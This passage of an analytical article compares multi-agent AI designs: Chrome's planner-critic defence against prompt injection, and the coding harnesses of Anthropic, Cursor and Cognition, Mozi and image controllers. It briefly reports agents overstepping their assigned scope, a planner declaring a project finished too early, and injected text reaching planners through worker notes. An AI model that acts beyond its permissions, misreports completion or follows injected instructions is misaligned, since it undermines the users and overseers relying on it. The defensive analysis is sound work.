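Google says the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired this design, but the design keeps untrusted text away from the critic rather than the planner. The planner can therefore adapt to what it finds on a page, but an injected instruction can still change which actions it proposes, so the design lacks control-flow integrity. Safety then depends on the critic and the other defences stopping harmful actions.

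Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use. In the full design, one list contains the sites the agent may read, and another contains the sites where it may also click and type. A separate component decides whether a new site is relevant to the task, again without seeing untrusted web content. As of December 2025, Google had implemented only a simpler version that tracked the second list.

The agent also asks for the user's approval before visiting certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical records, and before signing in with a saved password. It tries to do the same before making purchases or payments and before sending messages, so it should ask before sending the schedule email from a webmail page. A work log shows each step, and the user can take over at any time.

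*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes the same main layers and adds that Chrome's history marks the background pages the agent visited. Google tests the system with automated attacks and pays researchers up to $20,000 for finding serious flaws. Neither account gives an attack success rate or the share of ordinary tasks that the critic wrongly blocks, so outsiders can't compare this design with the ones tested on AgentDojo.

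A critic that doesn't read the page also can't detect every problem. If a false review leads the planner to choose a worse T-shirt, adding that shirt to the cart still fits the user's request. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planner but argues that the critic's job is simpler.

### Authority that the logs leave out

A log of tool calls records what a component did, which may be much less than it could have done. Suppose an assistant has had an email tool for a year but has only read the calendar. Its log looks the same as that of an assistant with read-only access, but a single injected instruction could do far more damage through the assistant with the email tool. The log also may not show what information the component could see.

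Anthropic also can't reliably link separate API calls into a session or see how its customers arrange their agents. It therefore can't tell whether a call came from a planner or a generator, or whether someone reviewed the result afterwards, so researchers can't use its API data to test whether confining generators reduces harm.

Developers could record what each component of a system may do. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose that each application come with a specification listing its agents, tools, data sources, points for human review, and the permissions of each component. Software between the components would enforce these permissions and log the relevant events. They have built a prototype of the main mechanisms, but not a product with real users. If several companies kept such records, researchers could compare incidents between planners that read untrusted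 data and planners that don't, adjusting for the kind of task.

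## Builders' case reports: strict plans, loose plans and single writers

Anthropic, Cursor and Cognition, which all sell coding agents, have published detailed accounts of why they divided the work as they did, including which designs they tried and dropped. Usage records seldom contain this information. The three companies differ mainly on how much the planner should decide in advance and how many components may change the same work.

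### Anthropic's harness for building software

Prithvi Rajasekaran, who built Anthropic's planner-generator-evaluator harness, set out to fix two faults in long coding runs (*Harness design for long-running application development*, 2026). Models lost track of the job as their context windows filled up, and they praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre. A separate evaluator was also too generous at first, but Rajasekaran found that making it strict was much easier than making a generator criticise its own work.

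He first tried this pair on web page design. The evaluator opened each page, scored it on four written criteria, such as originality, and sent the generator a critique. The generator revised each page 5 to 15 times. Scores generally rose, though he regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. Even the first versions, made before any feedback, were better than pages made without the criteria. Part of the gain therefore came from giving the generator the criteria, which doesn't require a second component.

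For whole applications, he added a planner that writes the specification users previously had to supply. The planner leaves implementation details to the generator to limit how far the planner's mistakes spread. For example, if the planner chose a bad way to store a video game's levels, that could cause problems in both the level editor and the test mode.

A specification this loose doesn't define any tests, so the generator and evaluator had to agree on them before each sprint, or round of work. The generator proposed the tests and the evaluator reviewed them. For the third sprint, they agreed on 27 criteria for the level editor alone.

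Rajasekaran compared the harness with a single agent by asking both to build a program for making retro video games. Both used the model Opus 4.5. The harness's planner expanded his one-sentence request into 16 features over ten sprints. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, but its game was broken because the characters did not respond to the controls. The harness took six hours and cost $200. Its game was playable, although he got stuck at a wall too high to jump over.

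Each arrangement was run once, and the person who built the harness judged the results. The difference between a broken game and a working one is hard to dispute, but it could come from the planner, the evaluator or the much larger budget.

Rajasekaran also had to correct the evaluator over several rounds. In early runs, it found real faults, judged them minor and approved the work. He read its logs for judgements he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. A developer who copies the design without correcting the evaluator in this way may get one that approves nearly everything.

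### What Opus 4.6 made unnecessary

Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the harness. He first removed so much at once that he could not match the earlier results or tell which parts mattered, so he began removing one component at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 while he was doing this.

With the new model, he dropped the sprints because the generator could keep a long build coherent without them. He moved the evaluator from the end of each sprint to the end of the build. An earlier harness had periodically restarted the model with a fresh context and a handover note, because Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early when it neared what it treated as its context limit. These restarts were already unnecessary with Opus 4.5.

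He kept the planner because without it the generator started coding immediately and built fewer features. He also kept the evaluator, but concluded that it is worth its cost only for tasks the model cannot do reliably alone.

The simplified harness built a music production program from a single sentence in about four hours, for $124. The generator worked for more than two of those hours without sprints. The evaluator then found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and, in its next round, that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. Such features look finished on screen, so an evaluator that only checked screenshots could have missed these faults.

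No agent attempted the music program alone, so this run can't show how much the harness still helped. The run also can't show that removing the sprints saved money, because the model, the harness and the task all differed from the first test.

### Anthropic's research system

A planner has more to specify when it directs several generators at once. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search, starts three to five subagents in parallel, reads their findings and decides whether to search further. The lead agent writes the answer, and another agent adds the citations.

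At first, Anthropic's lead agent gave subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The prompts also suggest how much effort to spend, because early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question.

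These instructions are stricter than the ones in Rajasekaran's harness, but they mainly limit what each subagent covers. A subagent still chooses its own searches and changes them as it learns more. Two subagents may return conflicting findings, but they can't break each other's work, because each one only gathers information.

Anthropic reports that a lead agent running Opus 4, with subagents running the cheaper Sonnet 4, beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. It doesn't give the scores, so the rise could be from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%. Anthropic also reports that, compared with a chat, single agents use about four times as many tokens and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many.

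Much of the gain may therefore come from using more tokens. Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. It sees this as support for subagents, which let a system use more tokens than one agent has room for. But Kim and colleagues found that a planner with generators was no better on average at web research than a single agent with the same iteration limit.

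Anthropic warned that most coding tasks suited this design less well, because they have fewer parts that can proceed independently.

### Cognition's single writer

A day earlier, Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had argued against dividing the work at all. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) gives the example of copying Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent misunderstands its task and builds a background that belongs in Super Mario Bros., and another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two.

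Sending both subagents the full request would reduce the misunderstandings, but the bird and the background could still have different visual styles, because each subagent makes unwritten choices that the other can't see. Yan therefore recommended a single agent that does everything in sequence, with a second model to condense the history when it grows too long.

He also described a division of labour that coding tools had largely abandoned. In 2024, many of them used a large model as the planner, to describe an edit, and a small model as the generator, to rewrite the file. The small model often misread slight ambiguities in the description, so by 2025 one model more often did both jobs.

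Ten months later, Yan (2026) partly changed his mind in *Multi-Agents*. He still opposed having several agents write in parallel, but reported success with systems in which other agents advise a single writer.

One of these advisers is a reviewer that reads Devin's code without seeing any of Devin's earlier work. Yan reports that it finds an average of two bugs in each proposed set of changes, about 58% of them severe. He argues that a short, clean context makes the reviewer better at noticing problems, even when the same model wrote the code. Devin then compares the reviewer's comments with the user's instructions and decides which comments to act on.

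Rajasekaran's evaluator, by contrast, agrees on the tests in advance. The two designs should catch different faults. A reviewer that hasn't seen the request can question an insecure method the user asked for, but will have trouble noticing that a requested feature is missing. Yan doesn't say how many of the reported bugs were false alarms, or how many Devin would have found by checking its own work again.

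Cognition also tried letting a small, fast model do the writing and consult a larger one when it got stuck. This worked poorly with Cognition's own SWE-1.5, which wasn't good at recognising when or what to ask. It worked better when both models were strong. Letting a generator decide when to escalate therefore saves the least effort with cheap generators, where it would be most useful.

Cognition now also has a manager agent that splits large jobs among several child agents. The managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they hadn't studied, and they wrongly assumed that the child agents had the same information they did. This product doesn't fit easily with Yan's rule, since several child agents may be writing at once. Giving them separate tasks may not prevent conflicts, because the bird and the background were also separate tasks.

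### Cursor's planners and workers

Cursor, by contrast, let hundreds of agents write code. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes its first attempts. All the agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file, which they had to lock before editing. They held the locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks, because no agent was responsible for the whole project.

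Cursor then assigned roles. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, explains why the first two versions failed:

- **A fixed plan.** A planner laid out the whole approach, a lead agent passed tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. The system had to wait for its slowest worker and couldn't adjust when new problems appeared.
- **A combined planner and manager.** One agent planned, assigned tasks, reviewed code and merged changes. It sometimes stopped starting workers, wrote code itself or declared the project finished too early. Lin concluded that it had too many jobs.

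In the version Cursor kept, planners never write code. A planner can hand part of its job to a subplanner, which can do the same. Each worker has its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it sends the planner one note covering what it did, any concerns and where it departed from the instructions.

These notes let planners correct their plans, but designs meant to resist prompt injection block this kind of channel. If a worker read a malicious web page, the attacker's text could reach a planner through the worker's note. Lin doesn't discuss attacks.

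Cursor tested the system by building a web browser, which took about a week and produced over a million lines of code. Cursor removed an agent that checked and merged all the work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. It also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, since many agents rushed to fix the same small mistake and got in each other's way. Lin suggests fixing the remaining errors in a final clean-up before release instead. That is reasonable for a research browser that nobody was meant to use, but a bank could not accept it for code that was already processing payments.

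The most serious failure came from the people giving the instructions. The first version of the browser had an architecture that could not be extended into a full browser. Lin blames this on the initial specification, and adding more workers would not have fixed it.

### Rebuilding SQLite

In July 2026, Cursor compared this system with a newer one. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin reports that both had to build SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. They had no access to the original code or the internet, and Cursor did not tell them about the test suite it used for grading. Cursor tried four combinations of models and gave both systems the same time limit.

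After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one passed between 11% and 77%. All four versions of the new system eventually passed every test. The old system also did so with Fable 5 as the planner, but it used 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 for the new one.

The old system's worst run, which used Grok 4.5, saved 68,000 changes in two hours, about 70 times the new system's rate. It also had more than 70,000 conflicts between changes, while the new system had fewer than 1,000 in its whole run. The number of changes is therefore a poor measure of progress, although Lin had earlier cited a peak of 1,000 changes an hour on the browser as a sign of high throughput.

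The new system has stricter rules about shared decisions. Planners must make design decisions themselves, and no two of them may decide the same question. They record these decisions in shared documents, and a separate agent reconciles any contradictions. Another neutral agent merges conflicting code changes.

Workers gained one freedom. They may now change core code outside their assignment if they leave a comment explaining why. Code that depended on the old version then fails to compile, and the agents responsible for it read the comment and adapt.

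In January, Cursor's Lin wrote that workers could handle conflicts themselves, but by July he had found that they tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. The faster pace of work may explain the difference, but the reversal is a reason to treat a builder's lessons as provisional.

The SQLite experiment is still the best evidence in these reports, because the tests were hidden and both systems used the same models. Cursor changed many rules at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one of them, and it doesn't establish that a team beats a single agent. The models had also probably seen SQLite's public code in training. Cursor left out GPT-5.6 Sol because it went into runaway loops under prompts that nobody had tuned for it, so the results may not carry over to other models.

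### Strong planners with cheap workers

The new system's runs varied much more in cost than in quality. Using GPT-5.5 for everything cost $10,565, while using Opus 4.8 to plan and the cheaper Composer 2.5 to write cost $1,339. Workers accounted for $9,373 of the first bill and $411 of the second. The planners cost about $1,190 and $930, so nearly all the savings came from the workers.

The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the mixed run 2.6 billion, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. The amount of work therefore differed greatly, although the article attributes the gap between the workers' bills almost entirely to price. The choice of planner also affected the cost. Fable 5 planned with fewer tokens than Opus 4.8, but its workers used several times as many as Opus 4.8's workers, and the whole run cost more.

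Running Opus 4.8 by itself cost $5,153 and would be the natural comparison for the mixed run. Cursor graded that run only informally, so how cheaper workers affected quality is unknown. Cursor also sells Composer 2.5, so it benefits if developers conclude that cheap workers are good enough.

Yan had already objected that showcase projects like Cursor's browser have a simple test of success, which most real software lacks. This objection applies even more to SQLite. The Decoder mentions a more practical case: 64 copies of an early version of Fable 5 did most of the work translating Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, into another programming language. The translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000. But a translation also has an unusually clear test of success, because the new program should behave like the old one.

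### Who may change shared work

| System | What the planner decides | Who may change shared work | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's software harness | Features and high-level design | One generator | An evaluator, using the running program |
| Anthropic's research system | What each subagent investigates | The lead agent writes the answer, and a citation agent adds sources | The lead agent judges whether the findings are sufficient |
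| Cognition's Devin | How to split large jobs | One writer, or several child agents with separate tasks | A reviewer with a clean context |
| Cursor's newer system | Tasks and shared design decisions | Many workers, with neutral agents to merge conflicts and split oversized files | Several reviewers with different information |

### Mozi: roles that software enforces

If a rule about which components may write appears only in a prompt, the components can break it. Cursor's workers sometimes left their assigned tasks to fix unrelated errors, and its combined planner wrote code when it was supposed to delegate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test acted outside their permitted scope, which is further evidence that a role given in instructions does not limit what a component can do.

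*Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug discovery system in which software enforces each agent's role. A supervisor plans a few steps and assigns them to workers. In the mode meant for real use, the software removes every tool that a worker's role doesn't permit, so the worker that searches the literature cannot start a resource-intensive chemical simulation. A second mode, for debugging, gives workers all the tools.

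The supervisor can revise its plan after each step, but long jobs follow fixed sequences based on standard laboratory practice. Software checks the data between stages, for example confirming that a protein structure is complete before a simulation uses it. The work pauses at critical points, where a scientist can approve the results, correct a setting or return to an earlier state.

In a demonstration on Parkinson's disease, an expert used one of these pauses to replace the software's prediction of where a drug should bind to its target. The system then screened 377,760 compounds against the site the expert chose. The pause was well timed, because a wrong binding site would have made the entire screening useless. Nobody has tested the resulting molecules in a laboratory, so the demonstration shows only that the process runs, not that it finds drugs.

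Cao and colleagues also compared Mozi with Biomni, another biomedical agent. With the larger of two models, Mozi classified 33 of 54 cases correctly and Biomni 20. With the smaller model, Mozi classified 25 correctly and Biomni 23. The systems differ in many ways, so this comparison can't measure the effect of filtering tools.

According to the paper's abstract, Mozi's safeguards "completely mitigate error accumulation", but the paper's list of limitations contradicts this. Workers still invent tool parameters and sometimes repeat a failed call until progress stops. Filtering restricts which tools a worker can use but doesn't ensure that it uses them well. It also doesn't protect the plan from untrusted text, because the supervisor reads what the workers return.

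### Image and video controllers

In most systems that make images or video, the generator has no tools to filter. A language model, called the controller, does the planning, and a separate image or video model renders the output from the controller's instructions. *Agentic Visual Generation* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) classifies these systems by the scope of the controller's decisions.

| Level | What the controller can change | Example |
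|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because there is only a fixed pipeline | An image model used directly |
| 1 | The input to a fixed generator | LLM-grounded Diffusion decides where each object goes before the image model draws it |
| 2 | Which operation runs | ViMax coordinates scripts, shots, characters and clips for a video |
| 3 | Later steps in the same task, after seeing a result | SLD finds mismatches in an image and corrects them |
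| 4 | Decisions in later tasks | OctoT2I records how well its tools perform and uses this to choose between them |

Suppose a character's coat is red in one shot of a video and blue in the next. A level 2 controller may plan both shots well and still deliver the mistake, because it isn't required to check the results. A level 3 controller can detect the change and order a new shot.

Even at level 3, the image model doesn't choose the next step. It does decide most of what the picture looks like, because a request for a castle at sunset leaves nearly every visible detail open. This freedom is safe to give a generator, since a bad image can't send an email or delete a file. The controller needs closer supervision, particularly if it can also search the web or publish the result.

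In *Generative AI Agents for Controllable and Protected Content Creation*, Khan and Asif (2026) propose letting people step in at every stage of such a pipeline. A user could edit the planner's list of elements, give the generator feedback or overrule the reviewer. They have not yet run their planned tests of the design.

In the proposal's formulas, the automatic reviewer scores each element against the user's whole request, so a good castle could fail because it doesn't contain the dragon the user also asked for. The generator would then try again with the same instructions and probably fail for the same reason.

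### Where the builders agree

All three coding companies now have a separate component check the generator's work, though Cursor removed its judge for a time. They also agree that generators working in parallel need a way to avoid incompatible decisions. Anthropic's research subagents only gather information, Cognition prefers a single writer, and Cursor has planners settle the shared questions first.

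The builders differ less about strict and loose plans than their recommendations suggest. Rajasekaran used the same strong model to plan and to build, so he lost little by leaving the methods to the generator. Cursor often pairs a strong planner with cheaper workers, and Lin argues that such workers do well once the planner has resolved the ambiguities. Yan's overly detailed managers show the limit of that approach, because a planner can only resolve questions about code it has studied. A sensible plan therefore specifies whatever several generators must agree on and leaves out what the planner doesn't know.

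This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent experiments would be. The companies use some of the same models and read one another's reports, and each sells the kind of system it evaluates. They also have little reason to report a project that failed completely.

Huang and colleagues propose a fairer test for image and video systems, which would keep the generators, tools, budget and evaluator the same and change only what the controller may decide. For coding, such a test would give a single agent the same $200 and evaluator as Rajasekaran's harness. Someone other than the builder would judge the results, over enough requests to rule out luck.
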